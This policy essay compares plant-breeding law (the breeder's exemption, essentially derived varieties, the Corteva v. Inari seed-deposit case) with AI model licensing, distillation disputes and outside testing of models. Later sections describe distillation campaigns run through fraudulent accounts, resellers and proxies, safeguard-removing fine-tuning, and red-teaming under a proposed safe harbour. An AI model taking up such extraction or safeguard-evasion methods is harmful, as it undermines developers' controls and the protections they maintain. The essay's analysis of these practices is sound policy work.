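Suppose a seed company sells a protected wheat that yields well but often catches rust, a fungal disease. A rival breeder buys a bag, crosses the wheat with a rust-resistant variety of her own, and selects the best plants over several generations. The breeder's exemption lets her do this without permission and sell the new variety without paying the company. She still can't sell the company's variety, or use it repeatedly as a parent to produce hybrid seed.

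Breeders value this freedom because each variety contains improvements from earlier ones. Bosse (2025), in *The breeder's exemption as the route to agreement in the EU debate*, calls it the cornerstone of the plant variety system. A company gives up control over the descendants of its varieties, and in return it can breed from everyone else's varieties. It also keeps a head start, since a rival who begins with a cross usually needs about ten years to bring a new variety to market.

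### The limit added in 1991

The original exemption required little breeding. A grower who noticed a red flower on a protected pink rose could register the mutant as a new variety and sell it freely, although nearly everything of value in it came from the first breeder. Genetic engineering made the problem worse. A company could insert a patented gene into a rival's best variety and owe the rival nothing, while the rival could not use the gene without a licence.

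Article 14(5) of the 1991 UPOV convention closed this gap by extending the breeder's right to essentially derived varieties. Anyone may still breed such a variety and obtain a certificate for it, but selling it requires the consent of the original variety's owner. A variety counts as essentially derived if it meets three conditions:

- It is predominantly derived from the original, and it retains the expression of the essential characteristics that result from the original's genes.
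- It is clearly distinguishable from the original.
- It conforms to the original in its essential characteristics, except for differences that result from the act of derivation.

Essential characteristics are those that contribute to a variety's main features, performance or value. According to UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023), a new variety is "predominantly derived" from the original only if it keeps almost the whole of the original's genome, far more than it would after an ordinary cross.

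Breeders can reach that level by backcrossing, which means crossing the offspring with the original again and again. The first cross gives offspring with half of the original's genome. Each backcross then halves the share that came from the other parent, so after n backcrosses the average share from the original is

1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹

Crossing a plant's offspring back to the original variety recovers, on average, 75 percent of the original's genome after one backcross, 87.5 percent after two and 98.4 percent after five. A breeder who backcrosses five times to add rust resistance to a wheat variety has mostly recreated that variety.

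UPOV sets no cut-off but suggests that each crop might have its own threshold of genetic similarity. The seed industry already uses such thresholds. For lettuce, if the similarity score is 0.96 or more, the second breeder must show that the variety is not derived. But similarity alone is weak evidence of derivation. Two varieties from the same cross can be nearly alike without either coming from the other, and breeders who select for the same goals from the same stock can arrive at similar plants independently.

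The owner of the original variety has to raise the claim, because the convention gives variety offices no role in deciding it. A court may then ask the second breeder for records of how she bred the new variety. Chinese courts handled 1,402 plant variety disputes in 2025, 57 percent more than the year before, according to China Daily's *Top court sets out resolution model for novel plant variety dispute cases* (2026). China's top court has since issued guidelines under which experts compare plants in the field or test their DNA.

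The convention also prevents a long chain of permissions. If one breeder owns variety A, a second derives B from A, and a third derives C from B, the third needs consent from the owner of A but not from the owner of B, because a derived variety never counts as an original. Nobody needs the first breeder's consent once the right over A expires.

Courts have struggled with the test. In 2009 a Dutch appeal court found that one variety of gypsophila, a cut flower, was not essentially derived from another, largely because they differed in 17 of 21 recorded characteristics. AIPH's *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)*, an article from a growers' association, argues that the few rulings worldwide contradict each other and make a lawsuit too risky. In early 2026 the Patents Court of England and Wales was considering another dispute, over the Nadorcott mandarin.

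### Why gene editing strains the test

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. An edited plant has one parent and keeps almost all of that parent's genome, so UPOV always treats it as predominantly derived. But changing a few DNA letters can alter a plant's height, flowering time or disease resistance, so an edited plant may be much more valuable than its parent despite being almost genetically identical.

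UPOV decided in 2023 that a variety can count as essentially derived however many differences it has from the original, even in essential characteristics. The Dutch variety board (Raad voor plantenrassen) concluded in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that this widened the original owner's protection. The change also leaves the third condition with almost no effect, since every difference in an edited plant results from the editing. The first condition still requires the plant to retain the original's essential characteristics, and it is hard to see how a plant can do so if those characteristics have changed. UPOV's notes do not bind courts, so a judge could still follow the reasoning in the Dutch gypsophila case.

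Owners of original varieties have a good argument for the wide reading. An editor begins with a finished variety and may need only a few years to change it, so the owner loses most of the ten-year head start that made the exemption tolerable. The objection is that a breeder who achieves the same improvement through crossing owes nothing, while an editor whose change supplies most of the plant's value must get the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse. A fixed royalty would compensate owners without letting them block the new variety, but the convention does not provide for one.

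### Patents and the limited exemption

Because American utility patents have no breeder's exemption, crossing a plant that has a patented trait normally infringes the patent even if the breeder never sells the offspring. Corteva's lawsuit against Inari is partly about gene editing of Corteva's patented maize. Bosse notes that the US Patent Office asked for views in 2024 on whether to create an exemption, but little has happened since the change of administration.

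Several European countries, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, have a limited patent exemption for breeders, and so does the agreement that created the EU's Unified Patent Court. A breeder may cross a patented plant and select among the offspring, but needs a licence to sell a variety that still contains the patented invention. If the wheat breeder used a patented plant as a source of yield but selected only offspring without the patented gene, she could sell the new variety without a licence.

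The exemption helps less than it appears to, because a breeder may spend ten years on a variety without knowing whether the patent holder will license the patent, or at what price. The uncertainty grows when a variety combines several traits with different owners. Some breeders therefore want a full exemption that would also let them sell the new variety. Bosse thinks the World Trade Organization's patent rules would permit one if governments justified it properly.

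A full exemption would cost a patent holder much more than it costs a variety owner. A rival who crosses a protected wheat gets a mixture of two parents and has to rebuild the good qualities of each. But a patented trait often depends on a single gene, which a rival could move intact into its own variety by backcrossing within a few years. The patent would then be worth little after the first sale. A limited exemption with a guaranteed licence at a reasonable price would be a better compromise, because breeders would know in advance that they could sell their new varieties.

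### The European settlement on gene-edited plants

The European Union argued for nearly three years over how to treat gene-edited plants, including whether to allow patents on them. In 2018 its Court of Justice had ruled that these plants were legally genetically modified organisms, which face strict controls. In 2023 the European Commission proposed lifting these controls for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to add to the proposal a ban on patents for plants made with gene editing and other new techniques, partly because it feared patents would block breeders' access to them.

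The ban was dropped in negotiations with national governments. Bosse (2026) reports in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation* that the Parliament adopted the law without it on 17 June 2026, and that late amendments to restrict patents failed to win the necessary absolute majority. The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but its main rules will not apply until 17 July 2028.

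The final text relies mainly on disclosure. A company that seeks the lighter treatment for a plant must list the patents and published applications it knows of. A public database will record these, along with any declaration that the patent holder will license the plant on fair and reasonable terms, but *NGT plant patenting* (García Vidal and Amils Arnal, 2026) points out that nobody will verify this information. The regulation's introduction invites governments to adopt the limited breeder's exemption but does not require it. It also calls for courts to respond proportionately when patented material reaches a farmer's field by accident.

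The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the first meeting of an expert group on patents for the second half of 2026 and a voluntary code of conduct on licensing for the end of 2027. The Commission must assess the effect of patents one year after the first such plants reach the market. If it finds serious obstacles, it must propose binding rules where appropriate.

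A dozen members of the Parliament objected in April that these measures do not replace a clear legal solution, according to the news report *Concerns about patentability of genetic traits linger*. They are right that the law gives breeders no new right to use patented plants. But the Parliament had little evidence for a ban. *European Commission publishes study on IP and agricultural biotechnology* (Bosse, 2026) summarises a study for the Commission whose researchers called the evidence on how patents affect plant breeding "thin". They expected many breeding companies to leave Europe if there were no patents, but they also expected patents to make breeders pay much more to check which ones apply. Most of the experts they consulted thought access to collections of breeding material did more than patents to concentrate the seed market.

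### Licensing platforms

Seed companies have partly solved this problem through contracts. Nine breeding companies founded the Agricultural Crop Licensing Platform, whose members may breed with each other's patented traits and can get a commercial licence on standard terms. Seed World's *The Agricultural Crop Licensing Platform Extends to Ornamental and Fruit Crops* reports that the platform now includes about 95 percent of the patented traits in commercial agricultural crop varieties. Vegetable breeders use a separate International Licensing Platform. If its members can't agree on a fee, each side proposes one and independent experts choose the more reasonable, which discourages extreme demands.

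These platforms give breeders some certainty that they will be able to sell their new varieties, which the limited exemption does not. They are voluntary, so a company with a valuable trait can stay out or leave. The agricultural platform also covers only traits in varieties already on the market, and its terms apply only in its European territory, so they do not help a breeder who hopes to sell in the United States.

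### What model licences allow

AI developers decide by contract whether others may build on their models, and their terms differ widely. Meta's licence for Llama 4 lets users fine-tune the model and own their changes. Anyone who releases a model built from Llama's weights or trained on its outputs must begin the model's name with "Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 needs a separate licence. Meta's earlier licences forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban in 2024.

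Google's terms for Gemma 3 resemble the 1991 rule on plants more closely, though this comparison is an inference. They define a "model derivative" to include a separate model trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly. A developer may distribute such a model without Google's consent, but must pass on Google's restrictions on use. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under the Apache licence, an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

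DeepSeek goes furthest in allowing others to build on its work. It published its R1 model under the MIT licence and stated that users may distil other models from it. The terms for the leading hosted models are much stricter. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the answers they receive but forbid them to use those answers to develop competing models. A comparable rule for seed would let buyers own a bag of seed but not use it to breed competing varieties.

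Open-source licences also fit models poorly. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code, but it does not define what counts as a model's source code. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, describes research by Duan and colleagues showing that, on one plausible reading, a developer could take a model under this licence and close off public access to its own version. She also cites an audit which found that 95.8 percent of models with a permissive label on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lacked the licence text that the licence requires. Many developers who build on a model therefore never see the conditions.

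### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused others of large-scale training on the answers of their models. Anthropic named three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said they had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger effort. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on its models.

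The US government supported the companies. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the campaigns can also remove safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

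In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning accusing six Chinese companies, including the four above, of systematically extracting abilities from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted. According to CyberScoop, the alleged methods included spreading requests over many accounts and cloud providers, buying access through resellers, and using proxies to avoid geographic restrictions.

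The companies have a weaker legal claim than the word "theft" suggests. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that a model's answers have no human author and therefore no copyright, so training on them probably does not infringe copyright. Copyright doesn't protect the behaviour that the student model copies either. The companies can still make claims under their terms of service, and perhaps over the false accounts, but the terms are hard to enforce against a Chinese company that signed up under a false name. This may explain why IAPS, an American policy institute, recommends trade restrictions and sanctions in its report *AI Distillation Attacks*.

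The harm is also uncertain. Writers at Just Security note that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably depends on the student model's design and its developers' skill. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict the practice. Moonshot and DeepSeek employ skilled researchers and publish their own methods, so they could probably build strong models without distillation, though perhaps later or at higher cost.

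### The charge of inconsistency

On 1 September 2026, about a week before the agencies' warning, the US Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. It argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and that requiring licences for everything would make training impossible. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the government of taking incompatible positions by calling it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers.

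Defenders of the warning reply that the agencies object to false accounts, evasion and breach of the terms of service, not to distillation itself. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reads the warning in the same way. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and *Adversarial Distillation*, a paper from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts distillation that the owner has authorised.

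This reply works for the false accounts. In 2025 a federal judge in California drew a similar line for books, ruling that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. The company settled with authors for $1.5 billion. A government can therefore consistently hold that anyone may learn from a work but must obtain it honestly.

The reply is weaker for the terms of service. Many publishers' terms also forbid using their articles to train AI, and developers used the articles anyway. If those terms don't matter when an article is on a public website, a Chinese developer that pays for its answers under its own name could ask why OpenAI's terms should matter more. Publishers have the better claim, because journalists' articles are copyrighted and a model's answers probably are not. The best remaining argument for treating distillation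 differently is security, since a government may reasonably want to keep dangerous abilities from a rival state. That would justify restricting exports, but it doesn't determine who owns an answer.

### Composer 2

Moonshot, one of the accused companies, also supplied the model underlying a product from Cursor, an American company whose AI programming tool has more than a million daily users. On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it was based on. Within hours an outside developer found a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Moonshot model, in responses from Cursor's servers.

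Both companies confirmed the connection. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to mention the original model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the original accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

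Kimi K2.5's licence is the MIT licence with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Cursor's revenue was well above that threshold, so the condition would have applied if Cursor had relied on the public licence. The partnership may have set other terms instead, and Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor complied. Cursor's users received only the model's answers from a server, so they had no licence file to read.

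Under the plant rule, Composer 2 would count as predominantly derived however much Cursor had changed it, because it has a single parent. Cursor would therefore need Moonshot's consent to sell it, and appears to have had that consent. The rule still seems harsh in general, because Robinson's figures imply that Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

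The EU uses computing power to answer a related question. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as keeping technical documentation, publishing a summary of the training data and having a copyright policy. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

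where C is the amount of computing each company used for training. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed amount instead. That amount is 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and 10²³ for others. The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification, but a company that modifies a systemic-risk model on this scale takes on all the duties for such models.

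Robinson estimates that Cursor used three times as much computing as the original model required, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore count as a new provider in the EU if a programming model is general enough to fall under these rules. The Commission's rule determines only who is responsible to regulators, and gives Moonshot no claim on Cursor's revenue.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can fall far below the threshold, even though it changes what matters most to regulators. Gene editing creates the same problem for plant breeders, since a small edit can have a large effect.

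### A closeness test for models

A counterpart to the 1991 rule for AI models would first need a way to establish that one model was derived from another. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an investigator with both files can recognise a derived model, much as a DNA test can identify a plant's parentage. The test has to measure how far the weights have moved, because counting the unchanged ones would mislead. Rounding a model's weights to compress it changes almost every number, but nobody would call the result a new model because its behaviour hardly changes.

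Investigators can sometimes tell whether one model was built from another without having the weight files. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, whose work Yuskeselieva describes, sent the same prompts to an original model and a suspected descendant, and checked whether their answers matched more often than the original's matched those of unrelated models. When the test reported a descendant, it was right 90 to 95 percent of the time, across more than 600 models. Those models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and heavy retraining like Cursor's might hide the connection.

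A test of ancestry would miss distilled models because they contain none of the teacher's weights. A test of behaviour could detect them, but it would also implicate innocent developers. Most language models learn from much the same public text, which now includes many answers from earlier models, so they may resemble each other as independently bred wheats do. UPOV's caution about similar plants applies even more strongly to models. An owner would need other evidence, such as account records or marks planted in its model's answers.

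A second question is how much the later developer contributed, which the plant rule ignores. Its treatment of chains of derivation would also give strange results for models. If a third company built on Composer 2, it would need Moonshot's consent but not Cursor's, even though Cursor had done most of the training. A better rule would use ancestry to decide who has a claim. It would then set each developer's share by contribution, measured, for example, by computing used or improvement on agreed tests.

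### An exemption for building on models

Legislators could instead guarantee developers a right to build on others' models. Open-weight licences already grant most of this, so an exemption would mainly remove special conditions such as Meta's user limit. Extending it to unreleased weights would go further than plant law, which does not require breeders to hand over their private parent lines.

An exemption would make the most difference for hosted models. Terms that forbid training on a model's answers would become unenforceable, so a developer could buy answers under its own name at the normal price and train a competing model on them. The exemption would not excuse false accounts. Companies in the same country could still use it against each other, which matters because the strongest developers can otherwise decide who may compete with them.

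Developers would object that their head start is too short. A wheat breeder has about ten years before a rival's cross reaches the market, but a rival can collect a model's answers and train on them within months. The objection is serious, and one response would be to let owners forbid training on a model's answers for only a year or two after its release. Even that short period would cover most of a leading model's commercial life, since developers replace their best models several times a year.

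A limited exemption like Europe's patent rule would let anyone train on a model's answers for research but require a licence to sell the result. It would help universities but do little for companies, because a start-up, like a breeder, would have to invest before negotiating a licence. The seed platforms suggest a remedy in which developers commit in advance to a standard fee and let an outsider settle disagreements. No such platform exists for training on models' answers, and the leading developers have little reason to found one while their terms let them refuse a licence.

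## Who may examine and test a protected product?

Rival breeders and AI developers want to make something from a protected product, but other people only want to know how it works or whether it does what its owner claims. American law treats these people inconsistently when the product is seed. A company that patents a plant often places samples in a public collection, where anyone can order them. But a scientist who buys the company's seed from a dealer may have to accept a contract that forbids experiments.

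### Why companies deposit seed

The US Patent Act requires applicants to describe an invention to the public fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A written description is rarely enough for a living thing, because nobody can produce a new maize plant from text alone. Applicants therefore began depositing samples in public collections and citing them in their applications. The Patent Office resisted at first, but a federal court accepted the practice in 1970 in *In re Argoudelis*, a case about microorganisms.

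Corteva made a seed deposit of this kind for its patented insect-resistant maize. In November 2010 it sent at least 2,500 seeds to the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a non-profit organisation in Virginia that stores and distributes biological material. The deposit must last for thirty years, five years after the latest request, or the enforceable life of the patent, whichever is longest. Corteva must replace any seed that dies. It also wrote in the patent that it had made the deposit as a convenience and did not admit that the law required one.

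Under Patent Office Rule 1.808, anyone who deposits a seed sample for a patent must irrevocably lift their restrictions on public access to it once the patent issues. The depositor may still require people to request samples in writing and give their names, and the collection then tells the depositor who received the seed. Under a plant variety certificate, by contrast, the breeder sends seed to a government store in Colorado, and the public can't obtain it until the certificate expires. Someone who wants to examine a plant can therefore get a sample much sooner if its owner chose a patent, even though a patent is otherwise the stronger right.

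Buyers of Corteva's seed also had to agree to ATCC's own terms, which allowed only research in the buyer's own laboratory and barred commercial use without ATCC's written consent. The 2019 version defined commercial use to include almost any transfer or use for financial gain.

### What Inari did with the samples

Inari is a start-up with offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ghent, Belgium, and was reportedly valued at $1.5 billion by 2024. It planned to use gene editing to shorten the seven to ten years it usually takes to develop a new seed. According to The Capitol Forum's *Corteva*, Inari bought deposited samples to understand the structure of their genomes.

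The Belgian company began ordering Corteva's seed in May 2020, through ATCC's European distributor. By Corteva's account, which Murphy summarised in 2024, the company had the seed delivered to a consulting firm in Massachusetts, which arranged the plant-health tests that an export certificate requires and then shipped the seed to Belgium. Inari obtained Corteva's seed from ATCC more than 200 times. Corteva alleged that Inari sequenced the seed in Belgium, propagated it and edited it to develop competing products. The route mattered because an American patent generally covers only acts in the United States.

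In 2021 Inari told Corteva that it had modified two of Corteva's patented traits, including the one in the insect-resistant maize. Corteva says Inari offered to sell maize with those traits only under licence if Corteva would collaborate on Inari's soybean products. Corteva declined and sued in September 2023. In its press release, Corteva (2023) accused Inari of stealing its work, altering the traits slightly and seeking American patents on the results. Breeders' earlier disputes about essentially derived varieties had involved similar small changes, but Corteva relied mainly on its patents, its plant variety certificates and ATCC's terms.

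Inari replied that it had bought every sample openly and had sold no product containing Corteva's technology. It added in *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026) that Corteva had itself bought and analysed thousands of competitors' deposits from ATCC over the past decade. This is a good argument that seed companies treat examining each other's deposits as normal business. It doesn't do much to defend Inari's editing, since Inari did not claim that Corteva had edited those samples to make its own products.

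### The refusal to dismiss the case

Inari asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that Corteva had accepted unrestricted public availability when it deposited the seed, and that anyone could therefore do at least what Inari had done. Murphy refused in August 2024. He reasoned that a depositor has to make its seed available but doesn't give the world a licence to exploit the invention.

Inari pointed out that a company with both a patent and a plant variety certificate could use the certificate to obstruct people who order a sample to understand the patent. Merely shipping or exporting the seed can infringe a certificate, though it would not normally infringe a patent. Murphy acknowledged the tension but found no authority for the broad immunity Inari wanted. The research exemption in the 1970 Act may protect some of these people, but he did not decide how far it extends.

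Murphy also allowed Corteva to argue that the plant-health tests infringed its patent. Inari had objected that the consultants neither grew the seed nor benefited from the invention. He answered that American appeals courts treat testing as a use of an invention, so even a check for disease might count.

That reasoning causes problems for university scientists as well as competitors. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a university can't rely on the traditional exception for experiments merely because it is non-profit, since research furthers its institutional business. An American agronomist who tests patented seed without permission may therefore infringe the patent even if she has signed no contract. Many European countries have a broader exception for experiments on the invention itself.

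### The right to "read" a seed

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division intervened in May 2026 without taking Inari's side. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) compared examining a deposited seed to reading the text of a patent. Because a seed's DNA cannot be read by eye, it argued that ordering a sample and sequencing it could not infringe where the law required the deposit. The department was concerned that a new company could not avoid an incumbent's patents, or improve on its inventions, without knowing exactly what those patents covered. Four firms, including Corteva, dominate the American market for maize and soybean seed.

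The department's lawyers limited this argument, writing that growing deposited seed commercially in the United States during the patent's life could still infringe. At a hearing on 29 May, a government lawyer stressed that the department took no position on whether Inari's exports, gene editing or commercial plans were lawful (Ritti and Vasant, 2026, *US judge probes line between access, exploitation in biotech patent row*).

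Murphy ruled on 21 August 2026. Corteva, Inari and the government had by then agreed on the following points:

- A patent applicant may deposit biological material but does not have to.
- A patent may or may not need the deposit to meet the disclosure requirement. Courts usually decide this only when someone challenges the patent.
- If the patent does need the deposit, the public must be able to learn from it whatever the disclosure requirement demands. Murphy called this "reading".
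- Reading is privileged, so it can't lead to liability. Ordinary patent and contract law govern anything else people do with the sample.

Murphy did not list which activities count as reading, because that depends on the technology, the patent claim and the gap that the deposit fills. MLex (2026) observed in its commentary on the ruling that sequencing might be enough to understand one invention, while another might require growing the plant.

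Murphy then upheld ATCC's restrictions. Inari argued that Rule 1.808 forbade them, but he found that the rule concerns only availability and "says not a word about commercial use or transfer". The Justice Department had argued that neither patent holders nor depositories should be able to use contracts to extend a patent's boundary. Murphy agreed with the department about reading but left the ATCC contract in place.

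Murphy also accepted that Corteva could sue under the contract between ATCC and Inari, although Corteva had not signed it. ATCC's terms set out the rights of "Contributors", meaning those who deposit material, and Inari offered no separate reason to exclude Corteva. A developer that distributes its model through another company could try to enforce that company's contracts with customers in the same way, though no court in the seed case considered that.

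Murphy left it to a jury to decide what Inari had done and whether it had broken ATCC's terms. In a later ruling, he narrowed Corteva's claims but refused to find that Inari had not infringed the patents, according to MLex's *Inari must face trimmed US patent claims from Corteva, judge rules*.

### How much the privilege protects

The privilege is hard to rely on because the agreed principles protect reading only where the patent needs the deposit. A laboratory that orders a sample usually can't know whether it does, and might find out only after someone sues. Corteva, for example, expressly declined to admit in its patent that the deposit was needed. It told the court that it did not object to anyone reading its samples, so the immediate risk from that company is small, but other patent owners have not said the same.

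ATCC's ban on commercial use creates a second uncertainty. To open their accounts, Inari's employees had ticked a box saying that the seed was for research. Before the ruling, Murphy asked the parties whether it would matter if a buyer lied on the form, or told the truth and later changed its mind. Corteva said the buyer's intention at the time of purchase was decisive, while Inari said intention was irrelevant. Kilgour (2026) warned in *The Checkbox That Could Break the Patent Bargain* that such terms could turn public collections into "infringement traps" for new companies.

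Her concern is reasonable because a start-up that studies a rival's seed almost always hopes to profit from what it learns. If a profit motive alone made the study commercial, only universities could safely examine deposits. Murphy's ruling should prevent this, since he protected reading itself and did not exclude companies that read for business reasons. The ruling gives much less protection to a company that wants to edit the seed and sell the result.

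Seed owners may respond with stricter terms. CROP Innovation & Business' *Seed Deposits Continue to Sow Discord* (2026), a lawyers' article written before the ruling, advised them to limit the use of deposits to what the law requires. It also warned trait developers to check the depository's agreement before starting work.

The trial began on 23 September 2026, and the companies settled three days into it, according to Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*. The full terms are confidential, but the companies announced that Inari would destroy the material it had obtained from Corteva's deposits and related material developed from it. Martin's *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* (2026) reports that the agreement also transfers the intellectual property in the edited versions of Corteva's traits, presumably to Corteva. The companies will negotiate some licences later.

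The jury therefore never decided what counts as reading the DNA. After the plants are destroyed, Inari's scientists would still know what they learned from the plants' DNA, and it is unclear from the published terms whether Inari may use that knowledge. This question would matter even more for a model, because an evaluator could delete its copy of the weights and still remember how the developer solved a difficult problem.

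### The 2009 letter

A seed deposit helps someone who wants to understand an invention, but it is much less useful to a farmer who wants to know whether a commercial variety will resist insects in her fields. Finding out requires trials of the seed as companies sell it, often over several seasons and in different soils. In 2009 American scientists complained that they could not freely run such trials.

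The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates insect-resistant maize because the plant makes its own insecticide. In February 2009, twenty-six scientists who studied maize insects at public institutions in sixteen states sent the agency a statement. They wrote that seed companies' agreements explicitly prohibited research, so that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". These questions included how well the crops worked and how quickly insects might become resistant to them. The scientists said the EPA's scientific advisers therefore received too little evidence from public researchers.

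The scientists withheld their names from the public record because almost all of them needed the companies' cooperation for their work. Several later spoke openly to the New York Times, which reported that scientists could buy ordinary seed or pesticide and test it freely but needed permission to test engineered seed. Companies sometimes refused or insisted on reviewing the findings before publication. Syngenta's agreement prohibited buyers from comparing its crop with a competitor's.

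Ken Ostlie, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, told the newspaper that in 2007 three companies had allowed him to compare how their maize resisted rootworms, beetle larvae that eat the roots. The next year Syngenta withdrew its permission and the study had to stop. A comparison is especially easy to block because any one company can end it by withholding its own product.

The companies replied that they worked with many university scientists and needed the agreements to protect their intellectual property and ensure that growers followed government planting rules. The second reason had some merit. The EPA required farmers to plant an area of ordinary maize near the engineered crop, so that any resistant insects would mate with susceptible ones, and a badly designed trial could undermine that protection against resistance. But a company could have required scientists to follow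 the planting rules without forbidding them to compare products. The need to protect patents also doesn't explain why a company should review an unfavourable result before publication.

The Justice Department's later argument about deposits would not have solved the entomologists' problem. Sequencing reveals the gene a company inserted, but not how much root damage a field will have after six years of the same crop.

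### Permission for public scientists

After university scientists and company representatives met to negotiate in 2009, the American Seed Trade Association published principles for research on seed already on the market. Companies were to give universities general licences so that scientists would not have to negotiate every study separately. The licences could cover yield, pest control, insect resistance and environmental effects, including comparisons between companies' products, and scientists could publish what they found. The licences excluded breeding and reverse engineering.

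Monsanto later said that it had such licences with about a hundred universities, including all the main agricultural ones. The licences fixed the most obvious problem, since Ostlie's successors could plan a comparison without asking each company to approve the design. They also let the company deal with one institution that was responsible for its scientists, instead of judging every scientist's motives.

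The principles remained voluntary, however, and covered only seed already on sale. They would not have settled a dispute that Nature Biotechnology reported later in 2009. University scientists working with the seed company Pioneer had found that nearly all ladybirds fed an experimental maize toxin died, and Pioneer had refused to let them publish. Regulators need such evidence before they approve a crop, but the principles gave outside scientists no access at that stage.

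Evidence of what changed afterwards is patchy, but at least one important result suggests that scientists could publish unwelcome findings. In 2011 Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that western corn rootworms had become resistant to one of Monsanto's insect-resistant maize traits. In 2009 they had collected beetles from fields where rootworms had badly damaged this maize. When raised on the maize, the offspring of these beetles survived better than those of beetles from other fields. The entomologists had said they could not properly investigate the risk of such resistance. The study does not prove that the new licences made the work possible, since Gassmann's team began collecting in the year of the letter.

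The restrictions also remained in standard contracts such as Corteva's. A university licence therefore works as an exception that the owner grants, and a farmer, journalist or independent laboratory outside a licensed university may still have no permission to examine or test the product.

An article on ArcaMax reports that plant breeders have called for genetic assessments of patented seed for years but have not got them. The exclusion of reverse engineering may be part of the reason, but sequencing a deposited sample should now be safer where the patent depends on the deposit.

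### Why nobody has a right to read a hosted model

Corteva had to make its maize available because it wanted a patent. A developer that keeps its model's weights as a trade secret seeks no patent and owes the public no equivalent disclosure, so the public gains no right to "read" the model. This comparison and the ones below between seed and models are inferences from two separate bodies of law.

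US trade secret law lets outsiders discover a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. This helps little with a hosted model, because customers can test its behaviour by asking questions but can't see inside it.

Open-weight models are easier to examine than any deposited seed. A researcher can download the weights, run the model and study its internal workings without telling the developer. The developer can't stop her by closing her account, though she may lack the training data that would help explain what she finds.

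The terms of service for hosted models often restrict testing. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, requires customers to get the company's authorisation before bypassing a model's safeguards to obtain harmful output. A tester who wants to know whether a model would help someone make a weapon has to ask it to do so, and the developer's monitoring software may mistake her for a criminal. The developer can then suspend her account, which stops the research without a lawsuit.

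The artist Reid Southen reported that the company behind the image generator Midjourney suspended his account in this way while he was testing it with the scientist Gary Marcus. In early 2024 the two published examples showing that Midjourney could produce images almost identical to stills from well-known films. The case resembles Ostlie's, except that Ostlie needed permission before he planted anything, while Southen could begin his tests and lost access once he found something.

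### A safe harbour for testers

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked developers to promise legal protection, and protection from losing their accounts, to researchers who test models in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. Hundreds of researchers signed a supporting letter.

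The proposal is modest because it would require no more access than ordinary customers have. But it is hard to tell who is acting in good faith, since anyone caught extracting dangerous instructions could claim to be a researcher. The legal protection is fairly easy to offer because a court can examine that claim afterward, by asking whether the person reported the flaw and whether they caused harm. Monitoring software, however, has to classify requests as they arrive.

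For this reason, Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers, and that they give suspended users an independent appeal. The 2009 seed principles also relied on universities, and a general university licence would suit model testing well. But it would leave out independent researchers such as Southen unless another organisation could vouch for them.

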